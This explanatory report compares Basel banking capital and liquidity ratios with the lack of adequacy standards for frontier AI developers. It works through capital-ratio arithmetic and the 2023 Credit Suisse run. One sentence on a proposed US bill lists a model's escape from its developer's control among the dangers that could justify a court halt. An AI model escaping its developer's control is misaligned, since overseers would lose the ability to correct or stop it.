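# Compliance metrics in banking regulation and their absence in AI safety

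## What makes a rule measurable

Banking regulators judge a bank's safety largely by a few published ratios. The best known is the capital ratio, which divides the bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets. Capital is the funding that takes losses before depositors do, and risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its riskiness. The strictest form of the ratio counts only common equity (CET1), roughly the shareholders' own stake, and the international Basel standards set its minimum at 4.5%. Anyone can find a large bank's CET1 ratio in its quarterly report and compare it with that minimum and with the ratio of a bank in another country.

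AI developers publish safety test results, descriptions of safeguards, and policies on dangerous capabilities. None publishes a figure that shows whether it is safe enough, because nobody has set a minimum to compare it with. The closest equivalent is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, which has a panel grade leading developers twice a year. In a 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the grading did not suit a company whose models users can download and modify. No regulator acts against a company because of its grade.

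### The two bodies of rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the standards for banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt had caused trouble well beyond Germany. It now has 45 members, all central banks or banking supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions, according to *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025), a lecture by three members of the Committee's Secretariat. The Committee is neither a treaty body nor an international organisation, as Ortino explains in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, and its charter states that its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2018). Its members agree on each standard by consensus, commit to writing it into their own law by a set date, and accept reviews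 of whether they did. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules. Banks are bound only by the resulting laws, so a bank in Frankfurt that runs short of capital breaks European law. A country that leaves a standard out of its law faces no court. Many countries outside the Committee also copy the standards.

Rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are much newer. They began with safety frameworks, published policies in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Governments have since built laws around this practice. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The United States has no federal statute of this kind. *United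 States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that the federal government prefers voluntary arrangements, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that several bills in Congress have yet to pass. Several states have passed their own laws. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made large developers publish their safety frameworks and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

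California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, describes SB 53 as largely a matter of public reporting. Under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify" in their paper of that name. The Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty against a company that fails to publish a framework, but the statute sets no level of risk that the company has to stay below. In November 2026 the Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. None of that was law as legislators prepared to return on 7 December, Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to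 stop rogue AI*.

### Five tests of a compliance metric

A compliance metric is a number that shows whether somebody has kept a rule. It has to pass five tests to show this well.

1. The same facts give the same number. Two banks that hold identical mortgages, and that use the risk weights laid down in regulation, arrive at identical risk-weighted assets.
2. It is scaled to size. The leverage ratio, which is Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some debt-like instruments that can absorb losses) divided by total exposure, with no risk weights, has a minimum of 3%: CHF 3 for a bank with CHF 100 of exposure, CHF 3 billion for a bank with CHF 100 billion.
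3. An outsider can check it. Pillar 3, the disclosure part of the Basel framework, makes banks publish capital and risk figures in set formats, so an analyst can redo the division.
4. It moves with the risk. At the 8% minimum for total capital, a CHF 100 loan with a risk weight of 30% needs CHF 2.40 of capital, and one with a weight of 100% needs CHF 8.
5. A stated minimum or maximum has consequences. A bank whose CET1 ratio sinks into the buffer above the 4.5% minimum has to restrict its dividends and bonuses.

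No banking metric passes all five cleanly. The leverage ratio is simple and hard to dispute, but it sets the same requirement for two banks of the same size even if one lends to far riskier borrowers. Risk weights correct for that, but supervisors let some banks calculate them with an internal model, the bank's own statistical model of how often borrowers default and how much it then loses. Esho and colleagues report a persistent gap between these weights and the standard ones, and much of the gap is unrelated to differences in actual risk. Internal models make the weights more sensitive to risk on paper, but the same facts no longer reliably produce the same number.

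Regulators have responded by using several ratios together, so that one covers for another. On the CHF 100 mortgage with a 30% weight, the leverage ratio requires CHF 3 and the risk-based ratio only CHF 2.40, so the cruder leverage ratio binds. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) addresses a risk that capital ratios miss, which is that a bank with enough capital runs out of cash. It divides the assets that a bank can quickly sell by the net cash outflow assumed for a 30-day stress, and the minimum is 100%. An AI metric that failed one of the five tests would therefore be comparable to ratios that banks already use, but it would be hard to defend one that failed three or four by that comparison.

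### Entry thresholds and adequacy measures

Rules contain two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. Suppose a city requires sprinklers in every building taller than 18 metres, and requires each sprinkler to deliver 60 litres of water a minute. The 18 metres is an entry threshold, which determines who the rule applies to. The 60 litres a minute is an adequacy measure, which shows whether the owner has done enough, and a building's height can't show that however precisely it is measured.

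Banking regulation measures how much damage a bank's failure would do separately from whether the bank meets its capital requirement. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, names the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, using a score that reflects factors such as size, complexity and links to other institutions. The score determines which banks must hold extra capital, and how much. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reported that the 2026 list has 29 banks and that BNP Paribas's extra buffer rises from 1.5% to 2%, while JPMorgan's remains the highest at 2.5%. BNP Paribas moved up the list because its failure would now matter more, not because it is worse run. It therefore has to hold more capital, and investors will look at its CET1 ratio to see whether it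 does.

In AI, the thresholds for coverage are fairly precise. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill built on a framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. An accountant could check most of these criteria quickly. A company that meets the thresholds has to test its models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and admit outside evaluators, but none of these duties sets a numerical standard for the result.

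The figures in the bill describe the size of a disaster, though they look like an adequacy measure. According to Baker Botts, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model if there is a foreseeable danger that it will soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or gravely injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Applying these figures requires forecasting what a model might do, and two competent forecasters can disagree widely about that, so the precision of "50 people" does little to satisfy the first of the five tests.

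Entry thresholds also encourage gaming. A bank that wants a smaller buffer can shrink the balances used to calculate its score shortly before the reporting date and rebuild them afterwards, so its real footprint over the year hardly changes. Supervisors call this window dressing, and it was common enough that the Basel Committee (2026) issued final amendments against it on 16 October. An AI developer subject to a threshold for computation or revenue would have similar reasons to stay just below it, whatever its models could do.

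### Why non-binding standards need visible numbers

A vague rule can still work if a court can enforce it. When a statute requires "adequate" protection, a judge can order documents, hear experts and decide what the word means in that case. A non-binding standard has no judge, so any force it has comes from scrutiny by other governments, investors, customers and the press. They cannot order documents, and most of them will not spend weeks working out whether the standard has been met.

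If a country that has agreed to the Basel standards lets its banks run with CET1 ratios of 3%, supervisors elsewhere can see that the banks fall short of the 4.5% minimum. They can raise the shortfall at the next meeting in Basel or make it harder for those banks to open branches abroad. Bond investors can ask for a higher interest rate, and large depositors can leave. Each can act for their own reasons without waiting for a legal ruling, because the shortfall is plain to all of them. If the standard asked only for "sound management of risk", the country could answer every complaint about equally weak banks by saying that it considers their management sound.

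This account of why a ratio helps is reasonable, but the history of the Basel standards supports only a modest version of it. Ortino points out that domestic interests prevail more easily when a standard is implemented because a country faces no legal penalty for deviating from it. He also reports a widespread view among academics and regulators that enforcement is the Basel Committee's biggest institutional failing, and that countries adopted the pre-2008 standards unevenly or only in part, even though ratios were in place. Some countries engaged in what the political economist Andrew Walter calls mock compliance, formally adopting a standard without behaving as it requires. A number gives outsiders something to react to, but it does not make them react or stop a government from bending the definitions behind it.

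Outsiders have less evidence for judging whether AI companies comply. Investors can see that a company has signed a voluntary accord, but the signature doesn't show whether it has kept its commitments. If the company has promised to release models only with sufficient safeguards, a competitor, a minister and a journalist may all suspect that it has broken the promise but disagree about what "sufficient" means. Even under binding law, much of the evidence stays with officials. The California Legislature, for example, exempted two kinds of documents from the state's public records act: critical-incident reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Outside auditors see more than the public does, but the companies choose and hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under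 soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Whether a number displaces judgement

There is a serious case against wanting such a number at all. A supervisor who has a ratio may stop looking at the bank. The most damaging evidence comes from Esho and colleagues themselves. Average risk weights at the largest international banks fell steadily after regulators introduced risk-weighted assets, while those banks' leverage rose sharply in the years before the 2007–2008 crisis. Someone who read only the risk weights would have concluded that the banks were getting safer. The same lecture calls setting minimums "as much art as science", so even the 4.5% minimum, which looks firm from outside, rests on a good deal of judgement.

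The second part of the case is about speed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an international body to set AI standards, but expected that fast progress would make it hard for those standards to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, though they also warn that delay leaves the public exposed. The Basel Committee does revise its numbers, and in November 2026 it agreed to consult on technical amendments to the LCR standard, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). But sixteen years separated the first Basel capital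 accord, of 1988, from the second, and a fixed AI limit revised that slowly would be obsolete long before it was replaced.

The objection about judgement is weaker than the one about speed, because banking supervisors use both judgement and ratios. Libnanews (2026), in *Banks*, reported that the European Central Bank's CET1 requirements and guidance for 2027 average 11.3% of risk-weighted assets, far above the Basel minimum, and that the ECB still asked 78 banks for corrective measures. About a quarter of the new measures concerned internal governance, which no capital ratio captures. The ECB's judgement also affects the ratio each bank must meet. Part of the requirement, known as Pillar 2, depends on the bank's own risk profile, and the portion of it that banks must meet with CET1 rose from 1.1% to 1.2% on average. A supervisor who distrusts a bank's management can raise its requirement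 by a fraction of a percentage point, and investors can see the change. AI evaluators can criticise a developer's management in a report, but they have no ratio to adjust.

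## How a capital ratio is calculated

A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets. Most of the arguments about the ratio concern the second method, and the example of a hypothetical bank shows why. The bank has 100 billion Swiss francs in assets, made up of 20 billion in government bonds, 40 billion in home mortgages and 40 billion in loans to companies without a credit rating. Depositors supplied 95 billion of the funding, and shareholders' equity is the other 5 billion.

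### What counts as capital

Equity is what a bank owns minus what it owes. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes depositors 95, so its equity is 5. If companies fail to repay loans worth 2, the bank writes the loans off, its assets fall to 98, and its equity drops to 3. Shareholders bear the loss immediately, without anyone having to decide that they should. Esho and colleagues treat this as the feature that sets common equity apart from every other kind of capital. Regulators adjust the accounting figure to calculate CET1, which leaves out items that would be worth little in a crisis, such as goodwill, the premium a bank paid when it bought another company.

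Regulators also count two weaker kinds of capital besides CET1. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) consists mainly of bonds with no repayment date. The bank may cancel the interest on these bonds, and they turn into shares or lose their value if the bank gets into serious trouble. CET1 and AT1 together make up Tier 1 capital. Tier 2 is mostly subordinated debt, whose holders get their money back only after depositors do. It protects depositors once a bank has failed, but does little to keep the bank open. Tier 1 and Tier 2 together make up total capital.

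AT1 absorbs losses only if someone acts or a trigger is met, and a bank may be reluctant to act. Credit Suisse kept paying substantial optional interest on its AT1 bonds while reporting losses quarter after quarter, and it issued expensive replacements to avoid alarming investors. Esho and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that such bonds absorb losses while a bank is still in business. The invented bank has issued no AT1 bonds, and its CET1, Tier 1 and total capital are all 5.

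### What the capital is divided by

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* lists the risk weights for banks that don't use their own models. Government bonds get 0% if the government has a rating of AA– or better, and national supervisors may also allow a lower weight for a bank's lending to its own government in its own currency. A mortgage gets 30% if the loan is between 60% and 80% of the property's value and the borrower isn't relying on rent from the property to repay it. Loans to unrated companies get 100%, or 85% if the company's group has yearly sales of €50 million or less. With larger companies as borrowers, the invented bank's sum is:

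RWA = (20 × 0%) + (40 × 30%) + (40 × 100%) = 0 + 12 + 40 = 52

Capital ratio = 5 ÷ 52 = 9.6%

A real bank also adds amounts for market risk, which is the risk of trading losses, and for operational risk, which includes fraud and failed systems. It counts promises to lend as well, and normally treats a company's unused credit line of 10 as a loan of 4.

The weights only roughly reflect differences in risk. Mortgages have six weights, ranging from 20% for loans of up to half the property's value to 70% for loans larger than the property's value. If repayment depends on rent, the weights range from 30% to 105%. Loans to unrated large companies all get 100%, whether the borrower is a solid manufacturer or a declining retailer.

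Even these fixed weights depend on the country. Some countries, including the United States, do not let banks use credit ratings to set capital requirements. There, the Basel Committee lets banks apply a weight of 65% to a company that has securities listed on a recognised exchange and that the bank judges to be "investment grade", meaning well able to meet its commitments even in bad times. If all the invented bank's corporate borrowers qualified, its risk-weighted assets would be 38 and its ratio 13.2%. In a country that does use ratings, the same unrated companies would carry a weight of 100% and the ratio would be 9.6%. Both calculations would follow the Basel standard, and neither would use the bank's own models.

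### Minimums and buffers

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets minimums of 4.5% for CET1, 6% for Tier 1 and 8% for total capital, and a bank has to meet all three at all times. A capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, made up entirely of CET1, is added to these minimums. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5% when they think credit is growing dangerously fast, and systemically important banks have an extra buffer that starts at 1%.

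A bank whose capital ratio falls into a buffer can keep operating, but the further the ratio falls, the more of its earnings the bank must retain. The scale below applies to a bank that meets its Tier 1 and total capital minimums partly with AT1 and Tier 2 and has only the conservation buffer to fill.

| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |
| above 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
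| above 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| above 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| above 7% | 0% |

The invented bank faces a limit on payouts despite its CET1 ratio of 9.6%, because it has no AT1 or Tier 2. Its equity has to cover the whole 8% minimum for total capital, which leaves only 1.6 percentage points for the 2.5-point buffer. That is equivalent to a CET1 ratio of about 6.1% on the scale, so the bank has to keep 60% of its earnings and can spend no more than 40% on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. It needs a ratio of 10.5% to escape the restriction. Another bank with a lower CET1 ratio, say 8%, could face no restriction if it had issued enough AT1 and Tier 2. Comparing only the published CET1 ratios would therefore wrongly suggest that the second bank is closer to a restriction.

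### What an internal model changes

An internal model doesn't produce a risk weight directly. For a loan to a company, the Basel Committee asks for four inputs: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year (PD), the share of the loan that the bank would then lose (LGD), the amount outstanding at default, and the loan's maturity. A fixed formula turns these into a weight. Its core is:

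K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

Here G converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, N converts it back, and R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. For large companies, R lies between 12% and 24%. The long first term is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula then subtracts the ordinary default rate, because a bank is supposed to cover its expected losses with provisions and hold capital for the unexpected ones. Adjusting for maturity and multiplying by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%) turns K into a risk weight.

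For a loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years, a PD estimate of 1.3% gives a default rate of about 16% in the very bad year and a risk weight of 101%. A PD estimate of 0.25% gives a bad-year rate of about 6% and a risk weight of 49%. A bank with 400 such borrowers would expect five defaults a year on the higher estimate and one on the lower, so several good years in a row could easily make the lower estimate look right. The Committee therefore wants PDs to reflect long-run averages, but someone still has to decide which years to include and how to adjust for them.

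Suppose the invented bank's model halves the weight on its corporate loans from 100% to 50%. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 12 + 20 = 32, and its capital ratio rises to 15.6%. Its loans and equity haven't changed, and losses of 5 would still wipe out the shareholders. But its ratio is now above 10.5%, so the restriction on its payouts disappears. It could also lend another 31 to similar companies, with money from depositors, before its ratio fell back to 10.5%.

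The model may be right, in which case the standard weight of 100% made the bank hold too much capital against these borrowers and gave it a reason to prefer weaker companies, which pay more interest and carry the same weight. This is a reasonable case for internal models. But an outsider who sees the ratio rise from 9.6% to 15.6% can't tell whether the bank has measured its risk more accurately or only more leniently. Supervisors have asked different banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and received different weights. Countries can avoid the problem by not allowing models, which the Basel Committee counts as full compliance.

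### The output floor

The Committee's remedy for countries that allow models is the output floor, agreed in 2017. A bank that uses models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with the standard weights. Its official figure is the model-based total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. The invented bank's standard total is 52, and 72.5% of that is 37.7. This is higher than its model-based total of 32, so its official figure becomes 37.7 and its ratio falls from 15.6% to 13.3%. Its room for new corporate lending shrinks from 31 to about 14.

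The Committee's stated purpose for the floor is to reduce excessive variability in risk-weighted assets and make the ratios easier to compare. The floor does this only in part, because a bank can still use models to cut its total risk-weighted assets by up to 27.5%. The floor also applies only to the total, so a bank can keep a very low weight on one kind of loan if its other weights are close to the standard ones.

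The Committee is also phasing in the floor, which started at 50% in 2023 and rises by five points a year to 70% in 2027, then to 72.5% in 2028. On that timetable, the floor would not affect the invented bank before 2026. In 2025 it gave 31.2, just under the 32 from the bank's model. With the same loans and capital, the bank's ratio would drop to 14.8% in 2026, 13.7% in 2027 and 13.3% in 2028. Each country has to put the floor into its own rules, so banks in different countries can be at different stages in the same year.

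For some banks the floor matters much more. In the Committee's illustration, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 using its models and 140 using the standard weights, so the floor raises the 76 to 101.5. If that bank had total capital of 8, its ratio would fall from 10.5% to 7.9%, below the 8% minimum. During the phase-in, supervisors may limit the increase to 25% of the original figure. The bank's risk-weighted assets would then be 95 and its ratio 8.4%, which meets the minimum.

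### The leverage ratio

The invented bank's leverage ratio stays at 5% throughout, because it has Tier 1 capital of 5 and total exposure of 100. Under the Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio*, exposure generally follows the accounting value of the bank's assets, plus amounts for derivatives, for lending and borrowing of securities, and for promises that aren't on the balance sheet. Banks generally may not reduce exposure to reflect collateral or guarantees on a loan. The Committee calls the leverage ratio a "backstop" to the risk-based minimum.

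| How the bank calculates its weights | RWA | Capital ratio | Capital needed for an 8% ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 52 | 9.6% | 4.16 | 5% |
| Internal model | 32 | 15.6% | 2.56 | 5% |
| Internal model with the output floor | 37.7 | 13.3% | 3.02 | 5% |

The 3% leverage minimum requires 3 of capital in every row. With standard weights, the risk-based ratio requires more than that, so the leverage ratio makes no difference. With the unrestricted model, the risk-based ratio requires only 2.56, so the bank must hold the 3 required by the leverage ratio. With the floor applied, the two requirements are almost equal.

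The largest banks face a higher leverage minimum. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio requirements for global systemically important banks* adds half the bank's extra risk-based buffer to the 3% minimum, so a bank with a 2% buffer needs a leverage ratio of 4%. Without this addition, the risk-based requirement would rise with a bank's importance while the leverage backstop stayed the same.

Even this ratio leaves governments some discretion. In exceptional circumstances, a country may temporarily let its banks exclude their central bank deposits from the calculation. The Basel Committee requires the country to raise the minimum to compensate and the banks to keep publishing the ratio without the exemption, so analysts abroad can still compare banks on the same basis.

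### Where the 8% came from

The minimum for total capital has been 8% since the first Basel accord, in 1988. According to the official history by Esho and colleagues, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s left supervisors worried that the capital of the big international banks was shrinking while their risks grew. Supervisors also wanted to remove the unfair advantage that let banks in countries with loose capital rules undercut banks elsewhere. The Basel Committee published a draft in December 1987, the governors approved the final version in July 1988, and banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

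After the debt crisis, the US Congress told American regulators to raise capital standards and, in 1983, to press other countries to do the same. American banks complained that stricter rules at home alone would hand business to foreign competitors. They were mostly worried about Japanese banks, which had become some of the largest in the world with very little capital by American standards and could afford to lend at thinner margins. The Basel Committee was making slow progress, so in January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal. International banks could hardly do without New York or London, and the two countries might apply their standard to foreign banks whether or not those banks' governments had agreed to it. Other countries therefore had to take the proposal seriously. Japan joined, and the rest of the Committee followed within the year.

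In return, Japan won a provision in the accord that let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as Tier 2 capital. Japanese banks held large blocks of shares in other Japanese companies, bought long before at much lower prices, so they could meet the same minimum ratio as everyone else partly with profits on shares they had not sold. That part of their capital shrank when Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989.

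The 8% was therefore negotiated, and the accord does not derive it from what banks lose in a crisis. The Committee chose it as a level that would strengthen weak banks and that most large banks could reach within a few years. The risk weights were just as rough. The 1988 rules gave mortgages a 50% weight, so the invented bank would have had risk-weighted assets of 60 and a ratio of 8.3%, just enough to pass.

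Esho and colleagues cite the Committee's 2010 estimate that banks need capital of 7% to 12% of risk-weighted assets to survive heavy losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate. Studies that weigh the cost of banking crises against the cost of more expensive loans put the best level higher, from a CET1 ratio of 10% to a Tier 1 ratio of about 20%. By these estimates the 1988 minimum was low, particularly as banks could meet half of it with Tier 2. The negotiators set it without knowing how much capital was enough, which partly answers people who object to any minimum standard for AI developers because nobody knows how much safety is enough. But the negotiators had one large advantage in that every bank already kept accounts that showed its capital and assets.

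### Which ratio predicted bank failures

A good capital ratio should be lower at banks that are about to fail. The crisis of 2007 to 2009 severely tested capital ratios and started a dispute that has not ended. Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros made the best-known case for simple ratios in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). They pointed out that catching a frisbee is a hard problem in physics, yet dogs and people do it well by following a simple rule of thumb. They argued that regulators had instead kept adding rules and staff, and that none had seen the crisis coming.

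Haldane and Madouros drew part of their evidence from about 100 large banks around the world, using ratios from just before the crisis. The leverage ratio separated the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted Tier 1 ratio did not do so to a statistically significant degree. They concluded that the extra complexity of risk weighting had added little. The result is hard to dismiss for banks of this size because they had the most elaborate methods for measuring risk. But the sample is small and only some of the banks failed, so a few cases could change the result.

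Later work found that the answer depends on the kind of bank. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. Among large banks, the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio, which agrees with Haldane and Madouros. Among smaller banks, both ratios helped predict failure. One plausible reason is that small banks mostly make ordinary loans, which the weight categories fit fairly well, while large banks also hold complicated securities, which the categories fit badly.

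Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, came closer to the opposite conclusion. Using new data on the 2007–10 crisis, they found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of the two, but only for banks operating under certain conditions. They also looked for signs that banks had manipulated their risk weights, which would make the ratio a less reliable measure of risk.

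In American bank data from 1989 to 1993, the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure about equally well up to two years ahead, and the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. In data on American banks from 1992 to 2012, the leverage ratio performed slightly better. These results don't support the claim that risk weights are useless, but they also don't show that the weights worked well enough to justify their complexity at the largest banks, where the Committee most needed them.

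The Clearing House, an association of large banks, gave the industry's reply to the case for simple ratios in *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016). It pointed out that many banks with excellent leverage ratios failed in the crisis. That is true, but it doesn't settle much, because no one expects a single ratio to identify every failure. Ratios should be compared by how many failures they miss.

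The Clearing House made a stronger argument about incentives. Because a leverage ratio ignores risk, a bank short of capital has a reason to sell safe assets and buy risky ones. The association reported that banks were already withdrawing from low-risk business in the capital markets. This incentive also weakens the evidence from the crisis. Before 2008, few countries outside North America had a leverage requirement, so most large banks had little reason to manage their ratio. The ratio predicted failure well under those conditions, but it may do worse once all banks are trying to meet a requirement.

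If the invented bank sells its 20 of government bonds and lends the money to unrated companies, its leverage ratio stays at 5%. With standard weights, its risk-weighted assets rise from 52 to 72, and its capital ratio falls to 6.9%, below the 8% minimum. If the bank used an internal model that gave the new loans a low enough weight, its capital ratio might not reflect the shift, but the output floor limits how low its risk-weighted assets can go. The floor here is 72.5% of 72, or 52.2, so the bank's capital ratio can't be higher than 9.6%.

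## Liquidity ratios and the bank runs of 2023

Banks can run out of cash because most of their assets are loans that borrowers repay over many years, while many depositors can withdraw their money the same day. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee added two ratios to address this risk. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) covers the next 30 days, and the net stable funding ratio (NSFR) covers the next year.

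### How the two ratios work

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress

High-quality liquid assets are cash, deposits at the central bank, and securities such as government bonds that a bank can sell quickly for close to their full value. To calculate the ratio's denominator, the bank multiplies each kind of deposit or other funding by the rate at which the rules assume it will leave, as Better Regulation's *LCR40 Cash inflows and outflows* sets out. It then adds up the results and subtracts the cash it expects to receive. Inflows can offset at most 75% of outflows, so every bank has to hold some liquid assets.

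A hypothetical bank has liquid assets of 120. Its stable deposits come from households with long-standing, fully insured accounts. Its less stable deposits include household savings above the insurance limit.

| | Balance | Outflow at the first set of rates | Outflow if less stable deposits leave faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable retail deposits | 1,000 | 5%: 50 | 5%: 50 |
| Less stable retail deposits | 500 | 10%: 50 | 25%: 125 |
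| Corporate deposits | 100 | 40%: 40 | 40%: 40 |
| Expected inflows | | –30 | –30 |
| Net outflow | | 110 | 185 |
| LCR | | 109% | 65% |

The bank has the same customers and bonds in both columns. It clears the 100% minimum at the first set of rates and is short by 65 at the second. The division is exact in each case, but the result depends on a supervisor's guess about how depositors holding 500 would behave in a panic.

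NSFR = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding

The minimum is again 100%. The numerator is the bank's funding, with each source weighted by how likely it is to stay for a year. Equity and long-term debt count in full, stable retail deposits at 95%, less stable ones at 90%, and most corporate deposits at 50%. The denominator is the bank's assets, each weighted by how hard it would be to turn into cash, from 5% for most government bonds to 65% for low-risk mortgages and 85% for most other long-term loans. Suppose the same bank has equity of 100 and assets of 120 in government bonds, 800 in low-risk mortgages and 780 in long-term business loans. Its available stable funding is 1,550, its required stable funding is 1,189, and its NSFR is 130%.

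### Who chose the outflow rates

The Basel Committee chose the rates to fit an imagined crisis. SAMA's *II. Definition of the LCR*, the Saudi central bank's copy of the Basel text, describes trouble at one bank combined with a shock to the whole market. Some retail depositors leave, some lenders refuse to renew their loans, the bank's credit rating falls by up to three notches, and customers draw on credit lines the bank has promised them. The Committee based this scenario on the crisis that began in 2007. It didn't publish a calculation deriving the 5%, 10% or 40% rates from those events.

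Some of the rates also changed during the negotiations. The Basel Committee's *Basel III*, the 2010 version of the liquidity rules, assumed that companies would withdraw 75% of their ordinary deposits. The 2013 version cut this to 40%. At 75%, the bank in the example would have a net outflow of 145 and an LCR of 83%, so the revision alone would have moved it from failing the requirement to meeting it.

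Banks had complained that the first version would force them to cut lending sharply, and GlobalCapital's *Basel Said To Eye Relaxing Liquidity Regs* reported that a growing number of Committee members were considering a softer ratio. Caiger-Smith's *Banks cheer as Basel waters down LCR plans* reported that bank shares surged when the Committee widened the range of eligible assets and delayed the start. This doesn't prove that 40% is too low, because the 75% was also a judgement.

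Countries can also set their own rates. The Basel Committee sets only minimum rates for retail deposits and expects national authorities to set higher ones where depositors are more likely to run. An international bank applies its home country's version of the Basel Committee's parameters, except that its retail deposits abroad follow the rates of the country where it took them. This is sensible because depositors differ between countries, but it means that two banks with the same balance sheet can correctly report different LCRs.

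India changed its deposit outflow rates in April 2026. The new rules add 2.5 percentage points to the rate for retail and small-business deposits that customers can move online, half of what the draft had proposed, and cut the rate for deposits from trusts and partnerships from 100% to 40%. The Reserve Bank of India expected the changes to improve the banking sector's LCR by about 6%, according to Financial Express' *New norms lift banks’ liquidity coverage ratio in Q1*. In the first quarter under the new rules, Kotak Mahindra Bank's ratio rose from 134.4% to 143.8%. An analyst at the rating agency ICRA attributed part of the improvement across several banks to the rules, so the difference between the two quarters would partly reflect the change in definition.

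### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was Switzerland's second-largest bank until the government arranged its sale to UBS on 19 March 2023. Its last ratios were good. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the Swiss supervisor FINMA, gives a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, three times the Basel minimum, and a leverage ratio of 7.7%. The bank's LCR was 203% at the end of 2021 and 192% in the third quarter of 2022, when it held liquid assets of CHF 227 billion. FINMA had required at least 150% since the market turmoil early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

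The first run began in October 2022, after rumours on social media that a large investment bank was about to collapse. Clients withdrew about CHF 92 billion that month, almost exactly the CHF 91 billion that the LCR scenario had assumed, so the bank could pay. But wealthy clients with large deposits left far faster than the scenario assumed, so other depositors must have left more slowly. Withdrawals continued after the 30 days that the ratio covers and reached CHF 138 billion by the end of the year, or 37% of all client deposits. Clients withdrew 24% of their deposits in Switzerland and 81% in the Americas.

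The second run was faster. Clients withdrew CHF 1.6 billion on Monday 13 March 2023, 2.7 billion on Tuesday, 13.2 billion on Wednesday, 17.1 billion on Thursday and 10.1 billion on Friday. On Wednesday, FINMA and the Swiss National Bank jointly announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. That night Credit Suisse asked for emergency funds. The National Bank lent it CHF 48 billion on Thursday and 20 billion on Friday, and FINMA says that without the second loan Credit Suisse would have been insolvent by midday on Friday.

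Wednesday's announcement was true on the figures FINMA had. The case shows only that a ratio can be correct, and comparable with other banks' ratios, without showing that a bank is about to fail, even if nobody cheated. Swissinfo's *Swiss National Bank wants more resilience after Credit Suisse crash* reports the central bank's view that meeting capital requirements is necessary but not sufficient to keep confidence in a bank.

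Part of FINMA's explanation is where the group held its cash. The widely watched LCR covered the whole group, but the parent company had to settle payments and securities trades in foreign currencies. Other banks began to demand collateral or payment in advance, and on the Friday Credit Suisse lost access to the foreign exchange market. FINMA concludes that the parent's foreign currency holdings mattered more for its survival than the LCR did. A summary by the BIS, which serves central banks and hosts the Basel Committee, adds that keeping daily payments moving used up a significant portion of the liquid assets, which were then unavailable for the withdrawals that the LCR assumes.

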